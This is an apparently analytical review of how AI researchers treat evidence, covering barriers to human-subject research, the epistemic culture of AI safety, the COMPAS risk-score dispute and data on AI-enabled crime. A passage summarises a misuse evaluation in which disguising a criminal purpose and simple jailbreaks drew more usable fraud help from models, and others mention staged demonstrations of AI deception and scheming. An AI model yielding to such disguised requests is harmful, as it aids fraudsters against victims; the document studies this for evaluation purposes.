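Respondents also rated how much different barriers had kept them from doing human-subject research, from 0 (not impactful) to 4 (highly impactful). Lack of time averaged 2.6 and lack of funding 2.3, followed by access to participants (1.8) and lack of collaborators (1.7). Doubts about whether human studies are robust or useful averaged 1.2, and technical and sociotechnical researchers both rated them 1.1. The two groups differed on not knowing how to run such a study (1.9 against 0.87) and on preferring existing datasets (1.7 against 0.71).

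Human studies are expensive. One interviewee estimated that a computational paper costs less than $1,000. Another lost a grant and could not run a planned neuroscience study of people working with AI, which would have cost about $300,000. But a shortage of time partly reflects priorities, since a researcher who thought human studies indispensable would take time from something else. The ranking therefore does not prove that more money would be enough.

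Bo and colleagues distinguish legitimate objections from bias in their interviews. The legitimate objections include that some trials are poorly controlled, that some studies are not designed to answer their question, and that some measures of constructs such as trust in AI are doubtful. Companies also update models too often for anyone to test every version on people. The complaints about validity they quote come from governance, sociotechnical and normative researchers. The people who know human-subject research best may be among its strictest critics, and a technical reviewer who rejects a weak trial may be applying the same standard as a good social scientist.

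Other reasons have little to do with the quality of the evidence. Some technical researchers were unfamiliar with qualitative work, and interviewees mentioned the "messiness" of human data and the low prestige of empirical methods in their communities. One woman in a theoretical group avoided human studies because she expected colleagues to dismiss them as "woman" research. A doctoral student whose adviser was interested only in benchmarks and artificial general intelligence planned to "shoehorn in" social questions while making the thesis look like ordinary AI research. Such pressures can stop researchers from collecting evidence at all, leaving reviewers with no claim to assess.

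One technical researcher thought qualitative evidence might be easier to manipulate than quantitative evidence. Bo and colleagues treat this as a partial view caused by unfamiliarity, but it is also a claim about method that could be true. Interviewers choose which quotations to print, just as benchmark designers choose which questions to include. Publishing the transcripts or test items lets others check those choices.

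Bo and colleagues do not want every paper to include participants. They warn of *human-washing*, their term for including people superficially so that a study appears valid, and fear it will spread if conferences make human research a checklist item. They name no study that does this, so the warning is mainly a prediction, though a plausible one. Reviewers can easily see whether a paper had participants, but they need training to judge whether the experiment supports its conclusion. Many technical researchers already favour uplift studies, which are randomised trials of how much AI improves people's performance at a task. These studies produce easily compared numbers, but the people who run them admit that realistic tasks are difficult to design.

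### Forums, forecasts, papers and prizes

Researchers also learn standards of evidence from the community they join. *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues, examines how this happens. An epistemic culture is a group's shared way of producing knowledge and deciding what counts as knowledge. Ahmed told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that the project began in 2022, when the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried was funding a community she already knew to be tightly clustered. Many of its members had come through effective altruism, a movement to do as much good as possible, and longtermism, the view that protecting the distant future is a moral priority.

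The study examines how the community develops and passes on its ideas through online forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions. Ahmed and her colleagues argue that these reinforce one another. They imagine a student who reads about superintelligence in a campus group, finds a career at an AI company through the forums, and spends evenings reading safety papers posted there. In a summary published by Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, they argue that this culture fuses moral convictions with claims to knowledge, and that anyone assessing those claims therefore needs to understand the culture too.

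Forums are the most concrete example of how shared standards spread. *From paperclips to bombs* describes how moderators on LessWrong, where many alignment researchers post their work, review each newcomer's first contribution and how users vote on posts. This keeps out careless writing but also favours people who already argue the way members like. Forecasting and prizes presumably work similarly. A forecaster must accept that it makes sense to put a probability on an unprecedented event, and a prize jury decides what counts as a good argument.

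*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), which proposes a code of conduct for the field, calls the study an ethnography and draws from it a concern about relying on trust and reputation. In 2025 Ahmed gave a talk on the field's "epistemic monoculture". The Science & Justice Research Center's announcement, *Shazeda Ahmed on Artificial Intelligence (Re)Invents Itself* (2025), said the talk would include preliminary findings from interviews with alignment researchers.

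The 2024 study explains how common standards could spread, but it is less useful for judging whether the field is unusually closed, because most research communities have preferred venues, prizes and ways of training newcomers, and Ahmed and her colleagues did not examine a comparable group in depth. Ahmed is also a critic of the field. In UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, she says policymakers should turn to experts on the social aspects of AI "equally, if not first". A critic can describe a community accurately, but it helps to have an account by someone with a different view.

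### A space between fields

*A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, a paper for the American Sociological Association's 2026 meeting, describes AI safety as a "trading zone" where universities, AI companies, nonprofits and governments cooperate and exchange resources. It treats the field's contradictions as useful features of a trading zone, whereas Ahmed sees a monoculture. Gil Eyal, a sociologist of expertise, and Anna Thieser presented an earlier version at Stanford. According to Stanford PACS's *Technology, Culture, and Power Speaker Series* (2025), that version drew on 168 job advertisements from 80,000 Hours, a career platform. Employers wanted candidates who combined academic rigour with industrial innovation, and independent thought with teamwork.

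The 2026 paper also analyses collaborations and finds that people with both academic and commercial credentials connect academia and industry. These findings are compatible with Ahmed's, because a field can be open to people from many kinds of employer and still expect them to share a training and an outlook. A criminologist or a librarian may work at a university and still have nothing that others in the trading zone consider worth exchanging.

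In a comment on *New talent is coming to AI safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, someone with more than twenty years in public health reported that several people had said former government employees were too rigid and rule-bound for AI work. The commenter replied that public health workers constantly make decisions about new problems with too little information. This is one person's account, but it suggests that even people with experience in the right sector may be dismissed because of stereotypes about their former employer.

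The sociological paper also examines technical experiments that make speculative risks from rogue AI tangible, some of which serve as "existence proofs". An existence proof shows that something can happen, even if only in contrived circumstances, but not how often. If safety researchers accept one staged case of deception as a reason to study deception, to be consistent they should also accept one well-documented injury as a reason to study that injury. Other researchers can often rerun a staged experiment but may be unable to reproduce an incident reported by a user. This is a reason to ask for better records of the incident, and sometimes to attempt a reproduction, but not to ignore the report.

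### Building outside academia

The field is separate partly because others rejected it. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, the AI professor David Krueger says that until recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe". The interpretability researcher Naomi Saphra compares their suspicion to what people feel when someone tries to recruit them to a religion. AI safety researchers responded by creating their own institutes, training programmes and forums.

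There were practical reasons too. Training a frontier model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips, which no university could afford, and federal agencies had little interest in funding alignment research. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the nonprofit Apollo Research, objects that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which he likens to three years at the pace of frontier AI. Peer review in computer science is also poor, with overworked reviewers handing the job to ChatGPT. Forums, by contrast, offer detailed criticism within days.

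The problems that Transformer describes come largely from a preference for people one already knows. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had recently vetted applicants to his team, said it was "just so much easier" to take someone he already knew than a random person from the internet. This saves effort, but knowing someone is a poor guide to whether their claim of harm is true, and outsiders are unlikely to know anyone in the field. Krueger reports that safety researchers give similar reasons for avoiding academic venues, saying that everyone they want to talk to already works with them, that they don't know how to write machine learning papers, and that they are too busy. Researchers in natural language processing complain that newcomers to interpretability "reinvent" existing methods as a result.

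Insularity can also lead researchers to accept false claims. Transformer quotes researchers who compare work on scheming by AI systems with the ape language research of fifty years ago, and warn that a close-knit group worried about rogue AI may read too much into a model's behaviour. They take the danger seriously and want stricter evidence for it. A community that checks its own favourite claims too lightly will accept some that are false, just as it will reject sound work if it judges outsiders' claims too harshly.

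The argument from speed supports preprints and quick feedback, but it does not justify ignoring people outside the circle, since reading a criminologist's paper takes only an afternoon. Moving back into universities would not guarantee a fairer hearing either, because academics once shut out alignment researchers. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the company set a "much, much lower bar" for claims about AI's benefits than for claims about its downsides. The source is anonymous and describes only one company, but such a standard would block harm claims even from insiders with impeccable credentials.

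Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation that has also given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on advanced AI. Ahmed told Hendrix that such disclosure is rare in the community, and that she had seen forum users advise one another to play down links to effective altruism. An outsider who doesn't know about such links cannot tell whether two organisations that agree reached their conclusions independently.

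### Accounts by researchers who felt excluded

Technical training does not always protect a person's credibility. In *Abstracted Away*, Raman, Gallegos and Srivathsa (2026) describe their alienation as computer scientists in AI research generally, not AI safety in particular. They recorded 16 hours of discussion over six months, analysed the notes for common themes and wrote up their experiences in a shared voice. In one episode, students had to delete unusual patients from medical records for an assignment on predicting insurance risk, and they recognised themselves among the groups they were deleting. They had to discuss how this might harm such people, then proceed with the reduced data anyway.

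Later, senior researchers cautioned them against being seen as "merely" the "ethics person" in their areas. Raman and colleagues call the resulting loss of standing *testimony abstraction*, in which others discount a critic as not technical enough, or a concern as naive or emotional. They had what Collins and Evans call contributory expertise in computing, but feared it would count for less when they spoke about harm. The advice may have been an accurate and well-meant warning about other people's prejudices, in which case it is evidence that those prejudices exist.

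Testimony like this can identify a filter that survey designers would not have thought to ask about, but it cannot establish how common the filter is. The account also combines three people's memories in one voice, which makes it hard to tell who experienced what, and it does not include the teachers' and mentors' side. The complaint about the patients whom the students deleted does not depend on anyone's feelings, because anyone with the full records could measure how much worse the model performs for those patients.

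Social scientists who write critically about the AI community report similar difficulties. Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf edited the journal issue that included Ahmed's study, and they assembled it from papers that had been hard to publish. Metcalf told Hendrix that many earlier reviewers had objected to naming power or found the papers too negative about the community. This is more direct evidence of rejection than the publication counts, but it is the editors' paraphrase of reviews from computing venues, and some of the papers may have had other faults.

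### The people missing from the survey

Researchers who attend a conference on safe and ethical AI are probably more interested in other disciplines than those who don't. Ten of the 17 interviewees had some experience with human research, and Bo and colleagues accept that their strongest opponents may be missing from the sample. They argue that the real effects are therefore larger than the ones they found. That is plausible for the difference between technical and sociotechnical researchers, but it does not follow for the gap between practice and aspiration, because including people with no interest in human studies would have narrowed that gap. The shortage of industry researchers also matters, because they work closest to decisions about which models to release.

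A better sample would not remove all the limits of self-report. People who believe that good researchers respect all methods may overstate their own respect, and may find it easier to report a lack of time than a lack of interest. Asking insiders about the field's failings is useful but raises similar problems. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews with 17 experts that included a question about the community's mistakes, but the interviewer's questions changed gradually, so a tally of the answers would be hard to interpret. Reviewers' decisions would be more informative than their opinions. An experimenter could send reviewers the same harm claim, supported by a benchmark in one version and by interviews of similar quality in another, and compare their decisions.

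## The COMPAS risk score and the criminologists' objections

The dispute over COMPAS was public, so anyone can follow how machine learning researchers treated evidence from two groups of outsiders, journalists and criminologists. In 2016 journalists reported that COMPAS, a score that predicts reoffending, wrongly flagged Black defendants almost twice as often as white ones. Criminologists replied that the journalists had misunderstood both the score and the statistics. Machine learning researchers then adopted the journalists' data as a standard test for new algorithms, but mostly ignored what criminologists knew about such data. Most of these researchers study fairness, so they belong to AI ethics rather than AI safety in the narrow sense. They had no wish to dismiss claims of discrimination, so hostility is unlikely to explain why they neglected criminology.

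### What ProPublica measured

Northpointe, a company since renamed Equivant, developed COMPAS, which stands for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions. After an arrest, the defendant answers a long questionnaire, and software uses the answers and some official records to produce scores from 1 to 10 for several risks, including committing another crime. Northpointe labels scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high.

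*Machine Bias*, published by the investigative news organisation ProPublica in May 2016, examined the score in Broward County, Florida, where officials use it mainly to decide whom to release before trial. Larson, Mattu and colleagues (2016) explained the method in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. The reporters obtained the scores of 18,610 people through a public records request and kept the 11,757 people scored before trial. They matched them to court, jail and prison records by name and date of birth. They counted a person as a reoffender if police arrested that person for a new crime within two years, excluding traffic offences and missed court dates.

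The reporters treated a medium or high score as a prediction of reoffending. Police rearrested 59% of the white defendants and 63% of the Black defendants with such scores, so these predictions were about equally accurate for both groups. The error rates differed much more by race. Among defendants who were not rearrested, 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants had a medium or high score. Among those who were rearrested, 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants had a low score.

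Sarah Desmarais, who had reviewed studies of 19 American risk assessments with a colleague, told the reporters she could find little research on whether such scores were racially biased.

### The criminologists' reply

Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp reanalysed ProPublica's data in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* (September 2016) and found no racial bias. They defended risk scores in general, which decades of research had found to predict better than professional judgement alone, but said they were not advocating COMPAS or the use of any risk score in sentencing. They feared that a faulty news story would turn policymakers against a tool that could help reduce imprisonment.

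ProPublica has published replies to many of the criminologists' objections. Northpointe had raised several of them, and ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* addresses those one by one. Angwin also annotated the criminologists' paper itself in *Pro Publica comments on “False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses”*.

Flores and colleagues argued that ProPublica had tested the score on the wrong people. Northpointe had developed its reoffending scales for people on probation or parole, whom ProPublica had left out. The criminologists thought this alone was enough to discredit the study. ProPublica told Northpointe that it had chosen pretrial defendants because the county mainly used the score on them. That is a good answer, because an audit of how a score affects defendants has to test the score as the county uses it, even if the developer intended a different use. The objection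 also applies to the criminologists' own reanalysis, which used the same pretrial defendants.

They also objected to the cut-off. COMPAS sorts people into three levels of risk and does not give a yes or no, so combining medium with high scores could inflate the number of false alarms. They recommended trying both possible divisions and published the results:

| Error rate | White defendants | Black defendants |
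|---|---|---|
| False positives, flagging medium and high scores | 22% | 42% |
| False positives, flagging only high scores | 5% | 14% |
| False negatives, flagging medium and high scores | 50% | 28% |
| False negatives, flagging only high scores | 80% | 62% |

A false positive is a flagged person with no new arrest, and a false negative is an unflagged person with one. The first row differs slightly from ProPublica's figures because the criminologists used a smaller file. Flagging only high scores reduces the gap in false positive rates from 20 percentage points to 9. But Black defendants with no new arrest become almost three times as likely as white ones to be flagged, up from about twice as likely. ProPublica made the same point to Northpointe. The criminologists' reanalysis therefore confirms the disparity they set out to discredit.

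Flores and colleagues had a stronger objection about statistical significance. Larson and colleagues had also tested whether the difference in rearrest between high-scoring and low-scoring defendants was smaller for Black defendants. The p-values were about 0.057, just above the usual threshold of 0.05, in a sample of more than 10,000 people, where even trivial differences are often statistically significant. The reporters still concluded that the score performed differently by race. Flores and colleagues were right to reject that conclusion, though the false positive rates do not depend on it.

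Their main objection was that ProPublica had ignored the accepted way of testing for bias. Under the joint standards of three American education and psychology associations, a test is biased if the same score predicts different outcomes for different groups, but not merely because the groups' average scores differ. Flores and colleagues found that police had rearrested 29% of white defendants and 35% of Black defendants with low scores, 53% and 56% with medium scores, and 73% and 75% with high scores. Among white defendants, a randomly chosen person with a new arrest had a higher score than a randomly chosen person without one 69% of the time. Among Black defendants, the figure was 70%. Adding race to a person's score, age and sex did not significantly improve the prediction. By this standard, COMPAS was not biased against Black defendants.

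The criminologists wrote that ProPublica seemed unaware of these standards and could have avoided its mistakes by asking a criminologist. This was partly unfair, because the reporters had interviewed Desmarais, and their methods article described a study by Jennifer Skeem and Lowenkamp himself that had applied the standards to a federal risk score and found no bias. However, the reporters did not use that study's test.

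### What each side had at stake

Northpointe sold the score, and Equivant's *Response to ProPublica* attributes the finding of bias to statistical and technical errors. ProPublica had an interest in defending its striking headline. Lowenkamp worked for the administrative office of the federal courts, and his earlier study had cleared those courts' own risk score. Bechtel worked for an institute that is part of CRJ, which promoted the reply by saying that ProPublica's conclusions had caused concern among practitioners and researchers. The reply appeared in *Federal Probation*, the federal courts' journal, and its authors acknowledged that it had not gone through blind review.

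The criminologists also appealed to their profession, concluding that the journalists were "better equipped to report the research news" than to make it. This is boundary-work of the kind Gieryn described, and as in his cases, it does not settle who was right. Readers did not have to rely on anyone's credentials because ProPublica had published its data, and the criminologists thanked the reporters for doing so.

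### Why both sides could be right

ProPublica measured how often the score flagged people who were not later rearrested, while the criminologists measured how often people with a given score were rearrested. Simple algebra shows why these two rates can support opposite conclusions.

Let p be the base rate, which here is the share of a group whom police rearrest. Let TPR, the true positive rate, be the share of rearrested people whom the score had flagged. Let PPV, the positive predictive value, be the share of flagged people whom police rearrest. The correctly flagged people then make up p × TPR of the group. For each of them there are (1 − PPV) / PPV wrongly flagged people, by the definition of PPV. Dividing the wrongly flagged people by everyone without a new arrest, who make up 1 − p of the group, gives the false positive rate:

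false positive rate = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × TPR

In the criminologists' data, police rearrested 39% of white defendants and 52% of Black defendants (p). Suppose that in both groups the score flagged 60% of the people who were later rearrested (TPR), and that 60% of the people it flagged were rearrested (PPV). Of 1,000 white defendants, police would rearrest 390, and the score would have flagged 234 of them. It would also have flagged 156 of the 610 others, or about 26%. Of 1,000 Black defendants, police would rearrest 520, and the score would have flagged 312 of them. It would also have flagged 208 of the 480 others, or about 43%. The difference in rearrest rates alone produces a gap close to the one ProPublica reported.

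One could equalise the false positive rates instead, but with PPV still at 0.6, lowering the rate for Black defendants to 26% would mean that the score found only 35% of Black reoffenders, compared with 60% of white reoffenders.

Alexandra Chouldechova and a group led by Jon Kleinberg both proved results of this kind, using COMPAS as an example. *Beyond Incompatibility* (Zehlike, Loosley and colleagues, 2022) summarises Kleinberg's version, which concerns average scores and needs no cut-off. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, and let x be the average score of people without a new arrest and y the average score of people with one. The paper's simplified form of calibration requires each group's average score to equal its base rate, p, so (1 − p)x + py = p, or x / (1 − y) = p / (1 − p). If x and y are the same for both groups, their base rates must therefore be the same too, unless prediction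 is perfect, with x = 0 and y = 1.

This result shows that a score cannot satisfy every definition of fairness when base rates differ. It does not establish which definition a court should prefer, so it does not excuse COMPAS. The statistician Andrew Gelman told ProPublica that the score might be unbiased from the sentencer's point of view and biased from the defendant's. A judge wants to know how likely a defendant with a given score is to reoffend, while a defendant who will not reoffend wants to know the chance of being wrongly flagged as a risk. That chance was higher for Black defendants under either cut-off.

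The algebra also doesn't make a gap this large inevitable. If PPV were 0.8 in the example and TPR stayed the same, the false positive rates would be about 10% and 16%. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) tests a newer theory on COMPAS and three other datasets. It likewise finds that greater accuracy reduces the total unfairness across several measures, while existing methods for making algorithms fairer mostly move unfairness from one measure to another.

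Even ProPublica confused the two rates while defending itself. It reported that 805 of the 1,795 Black defendants without new arrests, or 45%, had a medium or high score. Three sentences later it described the 45% as the share of higher-risk Black defendants whom the score had misclassified, but that share was about 37%. It also told Northpointe that a white defendant with a higher score was more likely to reoffend than a Black defendant with one, though its own figures were 59% for white defendants and 63% for Black defendants.

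### From a news investigation to a benchmark

Machine learning researchers took an outside dispute seriously and made a real contribution with the incompatibility results. ProPublica had compiled its records to check existing predictions, but other machine learning researchers then used them to train new predictors and compare methods of making those predictors fair.

Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, examined 558 articles on fairness from major conferences and workshops between 2014 and June 2021. COMPAS appeared in 81 of them. Only Adult, a set of American census records from 1994, appeared in more, with 118. Fabris and colleagues credit COMPAS with drawing attention to algorithmic fairness but doubt that it is suitable as a general benchmark.

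Bao, Zhou and colleagues (2021) explain in *It's COMPASlicated* how the COMPAS data became so common. The eight authors include Desmarais and a researcher at the American Civil Liberties Union, and together they have expertise in computing and criminal justice. A typical machine learning paper on fairness proposes a method and uses data only to compare it with earlier methods. Reviewers may ask for another experiment, and authors sometimes have less than a week to run it, so they choose a free dataset that includes race. Once an influential paper has used a dataset, later authors risk rejection if they omit it. Getting other criminal justice records can take months or years of negotiation with the agencies that hold them.

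Such researchers can easily forget what the columns mean. One of Bao's co-authors had reviewed several papers that treated a high-risk prediction as the desirable outcome simply because its label in the data was "positive". Other papers treat bail as a favourable decision even though many defendants cannot afford it and remain in jail.

Bao and colleagues agree with Flores and colleagues that machine learning researchers should know the testing standards that psychologists use, and that performance across the full range of scores matters more than performance at one arbitrary cut-off. They add that the two fields can misunderstand each other even when they use the same words. Psychologists call a score well calibrated when predicted risk matches observed risk, while machine learning researchers often mean that a score implies the same risk for every group. Machine learning researchers borrowed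 a problem from criminal justice without learning to discuss it with the people who had studied it, which is a failure of what Collins and Evans call interactional expertise.

The evidence for this neglect is partly indirect. Paper counts show how often researchers used the data, but not what they had read about it or discussed with criminologists. Bao's account of the incentives is based on experience in the field, not a study of reviewers. The history of a basic error in the data is more direct evidence that users seldom examined it closely.

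### The 998 people who should not have been there

Barenstein (2019), an economist at the US Federal Trade Commission working independently of his job, plotted ProPublica's data by the date each defendant received a score. In *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, he reported that the two-year file included people who should not have been in it. ProPublica had collected criminal records up to 1 April 2016, so it could follow people for two years only if they had received their score by 1 April 2014. It correctly dropped people with later scores who had no new arrest, but it kept those whom police had rearrested.

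This mistake added 998 reoffenders to a file that should have contained 6,216 people, which raised the two-year rearrest rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. It also made the score look more reliable than it was, because 61% of people with medium or high scores had a new arrest in the original file, compared with 52% in the corrected one.

Correcting the error did not change the main finding. The false positive rates stayed at 44.8% for Black defendants and 23.5% for white defendants, because they are calculated only from people without new arrests, whom the error had not affected. The false negative rate hardly changed, because 62% of the extra reoffenders had medium or high scores, almost the same share as among the other reoffenders.

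The correction matters more for the rates that Northpointe and the criminologists emphasized. The share of flagged people with a new arrest falls from 63% to 55% for Black defendants and from 59% to 49% for white defendants. The base rates fall to 43% and 30%, but they still differ, so the incompatibility remains. With these base rates, and PPV and TPR again at 0.6, the false positive rates would be about 30% and 17%.

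Barenstein points out that neither Northpointe nor Flores and colleagues noticed the mistake, though both had reanalysed the data looking for faults. Machine learning researchers had used the data for three years without reporting the problem. One team, led by Cynthia Rudin, had rebuilt the data from ProPublica's original database and may have avoided the error, but did not point it out. Consulting a criminologist therefore might not have helped the reporters catch it. Barenstein, who had no special standing in either field, found the mistake by plotting the dates on a simple chart.

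### Arrest as a stand-in for crime

Even with the dates corrected, the data have a deeper problem of construct validity, because they record arrests and researchers use them as a record of crimes. Bao and colleagues explain that police patrol some areas more heavily than others, so two people who commit the same offence may have different chances of arrest. If those chances vary with race, so do the errors in using arrests to measure reoffending. A method can therefore equalise error rates measured against arrests without equalising them among the people who actually reoffend.

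The same difficulty affects the data used to make a prediction. Bao and colleagues quote Sandra Mayson, a former public defender in New Orleans, who said she could infer little from a Black man's three past arrests there, because police arrested Black men all the time for trivial things. She said three arrests suggested something serious if the man was white. An algorithm that counts arrests treats the two records as equal.

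Researchers in other fields have improved the measurement of violence and crime by asking people about crimes they committed without getting caught, but the COMPAS data contain no such reports. The data also cannot show whether people whom judges kept in jail would have committed new crimes if released, since someone in custody has little chance to commit a crime outside. And the two-year follow-up is often longer than the pretrial period that a pretrial score is supposed to cover, so the data may count arrests that happened after the original case had closed.

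Both sides of the 2016 dispute used new arrests to measure reoffending. ProPublica described people without new arrests as people who did not reoffend, though some of them may have committed crimes that police never discovered. Flores and colleagues acknowledged that their outcome was limited to arrests, and they wrote that different rearrest rates reflect the justice system as well as defendants' behaviour. But later in the same paper they attributed the difference in average scores to "true differences in the likelihood of recidivism", which their data cannot establish. Their test shows that a score has a similar relationship to arrest in both groups, but if arrests are biased, a score can pass the test by predicting the bias accurately.

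Policing may not account for all of the difference between 39% and 52%. Bao and colleagues argue that the size of the error is unknown because nobody has a reliable record of actual offending to measure it against. They advise machine learning researchers not to use COMPAS as a general benchmark. They recommend that researchers who want to study criminal justice work with experts in it, and that those who only want to compare algorithms use well-designed simulations. They also warn that a fair score would not guarantee fair decisions, because judges can interpret or ignore it as they choose.

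Their paper appeared in the datasets and benchmarks track at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences. Publication there gave the criticism a prominent place in the field, but it does not show whether researchers acted on it.

### Accepting the criticism and keeping the data

Zehlike and colleagues accept the criticism but still use the data. They propose an algorithm that lets a decision-maker choose a compromise between calibration and the two kinds of balance in average scores, and they test it on simulated data, on COMPAS and on product rankings from an online shop. In their discussion of limitations, they call Bao and colleagues' concerns serious and agree that the data contain no reliable record of who reoffended. They keep COMPAS to compare their results with those of Kleinberg's group, and they say they do not intend the experiment as a contribution to criminal justice.

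This position is defensible if the experiment shows only that the algorithm does what its mathematics predicts. But simulated data can show that too, and Zehlike and colleagues had already used some. They also used the two-year rearrest labels as ProPublica had published them. Barenstein had shown that the base rate in ProPublica's data was inflated, and calibration, one of the paper's three criteria, depends directly on that rate. The decision to use the dataset fits the cycle that Bao and colleagues describe, in which each use of a dataset becomes a reason for the next.

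### Use of the data in 2025 and 2026

Warnings have become more common since then. *FairlyUncertain* (2024), a benchmark for fairness methods, includes COMPAS for consistency with earlier work but notes significant concerns about automating criminal justice. *Differential Adjusted Parity for Learning Fair Representations* (2025) uses the data but mentions heavy criticism of it, including for measurement errors and a lack of connection to real outcomes. Other papers give no warning. Six years after Barenstein's correction, *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical* (2025) describes COMPAS and four other datasets as well established and needing no further cleaning.

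The error still appears in recent work. *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* (2026) applies ProPublica's filters and keeps 5,278 Black and white defendants, the same number that Flores and colleagues analysed in 2016. It must therefore still include reoffenders whom Barenstein would remove. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), an experiment on parole decisions, does more to address bias. It balances its sample by race, sex and outcome, and uses synthetic profiles with equal base rates. But it still treats the reoffending label as the truth, and balancing the groups cannot reveal who committed crimes but was never arrested for them.

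Some researchers now rely less on the COMPAS data. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses 120 tasks from newer census data for its main evaluation and keeps COMPAS for a supplementary test. *Bias Begins with Data* (2025) offers 44 annotated datasets as a broader basis for fairness research. Criminal Justice Datasheets' *Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions (COMPAS)* records who created the data and why, the kind of documentation Bao and colleagues had asked for. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026), a law article, uses COMPAS to study criminal justice itself. It examines the data and the score's predictions separately for bias.

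There is no good measure of the overall trend in the use of COMPAS. *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (2025) found COMPAS in 30 of the studies it covered, behind the Adult dataset (48) and a German credit dataset (37). *A Survey on Group Fairness in Federated Learning* (2024), on methods that train a model across many separate devices or institutions, found it in 12 of 48 works. These totals include older studies and cover different specialisms, so they don't establish whether use has declined since 2021. The individual papers show that some researchers have continued to use COMPAS despite the criticism.

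Convenience is probably part of the reason. A free software package called AI Fairness 360 supplies COMPAS in a ready-to-load form, and both *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* and *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical* used it. Authors who explain their choice usually appeal to comparison with earlier work, but they do not all use the same data, which weakens this argument. *FairlyUncertain* uses data on 6,167 people, *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* on 5,278 and *Where to Intervene?* (2026) on 5,050. *Measuring and Mitigating Bias in Code Generated by Large Language Models* (2026) starts from 11,001 people and ends with 2,539 distinct records. Two methods tested on "COMPAS" may therefore have different results only because the files covered different people.

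## Crime records and criminology on the misuse of AI

The arrest records in the COMPAS data omit offences that police never discovered. Records of AI-enabled crime omit those too, and police who know about a fraud often don't know whether the fraudster used AI. Much of the evidence on criminal misuse therefore comes from capability tests, in which researchers ask a model for help that an offender might want and grade the answers. The tests show what a model could contribute to a crime, but they involve no real offenders or victims.

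### Testing how useful a model is to fraudsters

Mai, Gausen and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*, ran such a test at the UK government's AI Security Institute. They divided romance scams, identity theft and the impersonation of chief executives into six stages each, from planning to evading detection and reaching more victims, and wrote two prompts for each stage. One version of the prompts stated a criminal purpose, and the other disguised it, for instance as research for a security presentation. Mai and colleagues put the prompts to 14 language models in 20,088 evaluations and had another model grade each answer from 1 to 6.

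On the scale for ready-to-use material, 88.5% of the answers were refusals or generic information. Only 5.6% contained something a fraudster could use immediately, though the share was 22.5% for two models retrained to remove their safeguards. Disguising the purpose of a request raised the average grade by 0.86 points. Mai and colleagues conclude that the models gave fraudsters little useful information unless the fraudsters worked hard to get round the safeguards.

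The researchers tested only text, though they note that much reported AI fraud involves synthetic images and video, and they tried only simple jailbreaks. They relied on experts' judgement of what an ordinary web search would turn up instead of running searches themselves. They also graded answers one at a time, which cannot show whether AI lets one fraudster deal with a hundred victims at once. That ability may matter more than the quality of any single answer.

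### What crime records leave out

A fraud enters police figures as AI-enabled only if the victim notices and reports it and someone establishes that the offender used AI. Suppose there are 1,000 such frauds, victims report 200, and police identify AI in 20. If officers begin asking about AI and identify it in 60, the recorded number triples although crime has not changed. Better fakes could lower the recorded number, because fewer victims would realise they had been defrauded. The City of London Police, the national lead force for fraud, urges victims to report fraud partly because it uses their reports to understand new threats.

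Victim surveys sample the public, so they can count crimes that nobody reported to the police. They are much less useful for establishing AI's role, since someone who heard a grandchild's voice on the telephone may be unable to tell whether software produced it. Case files can show whether AI was used if investigators recover an offender's devices or chat logs. But these files cover only offenders whom police have investigated, who may be less careful than other offenders.

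Maras wrote *AI crime*, a review of the state of knowledge in January 2026, for UNICRI, the United Nations institute for research on crime and justice. Maras directs the Center for Cybercrime Studies at John Jay College in New York and has training in both criminology and computer science. The review adapts an existing classification of cybercrime. In crimes *against* the machine, offenders attack computer systems, for example with malware written by AI or by corrupting a model's training data. Crimes *using* the machine include fraud and harassment. Crimes *in* the machine consist of illegal content, such as AI-generated images of child abuse. Maras adds crimes *by* the machine, which autonomous systems would commit, and expects these to emerge in the future.

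Maras writes that "we don't really know" how common these crimes are. Court cases, press releases and news reports give examples, but countries have no standard way of defining AI crime or collecting data on it. Even the examples are often uncertain. Maras writes that criminals have "supposedly" used deepfakes in several kinds of cybercrime, and that victims "claimed" to have heard relatives in distress. Illegal content is easier to establish, because investigators have the image itself. In 2025 an operation involving 19 countries led to arrests over a platform for AI-generated abuse material.

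The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a government-backed review of AI risks, likewise describes a rising number of reported incidents but limited systematic data on their frequency or severity. AI safety researchers and criminologists therefore agree that better data are needed. Maras wants countries to first agree on definitions and categories. They would also have to decide how much AI must contribute before a crime counts as AI-related, since using a chatbot to correct a fraudulent letter does not make the fraud a new kind of crime.

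### Investigators, crime figures and offenders' own words

Where statistics are missing, researchers can ask investigators. CETaS's *AI and Serious Online Crime* (2025), by researchers at Lancaster University and the Alan Turing Institute, concluded that criminals were at an early stage of using AI but that AI-enabled crime was accelerating substantially. It named financial crime, child sexual abuse material, phishing and romance scams. According to Lancaster University's *UK law enforcement inadequately equipped to tackle AI-enabled crime*, the team spent four months consulting and interviewing people in government, industry and law enforcement in Britain and Europe.

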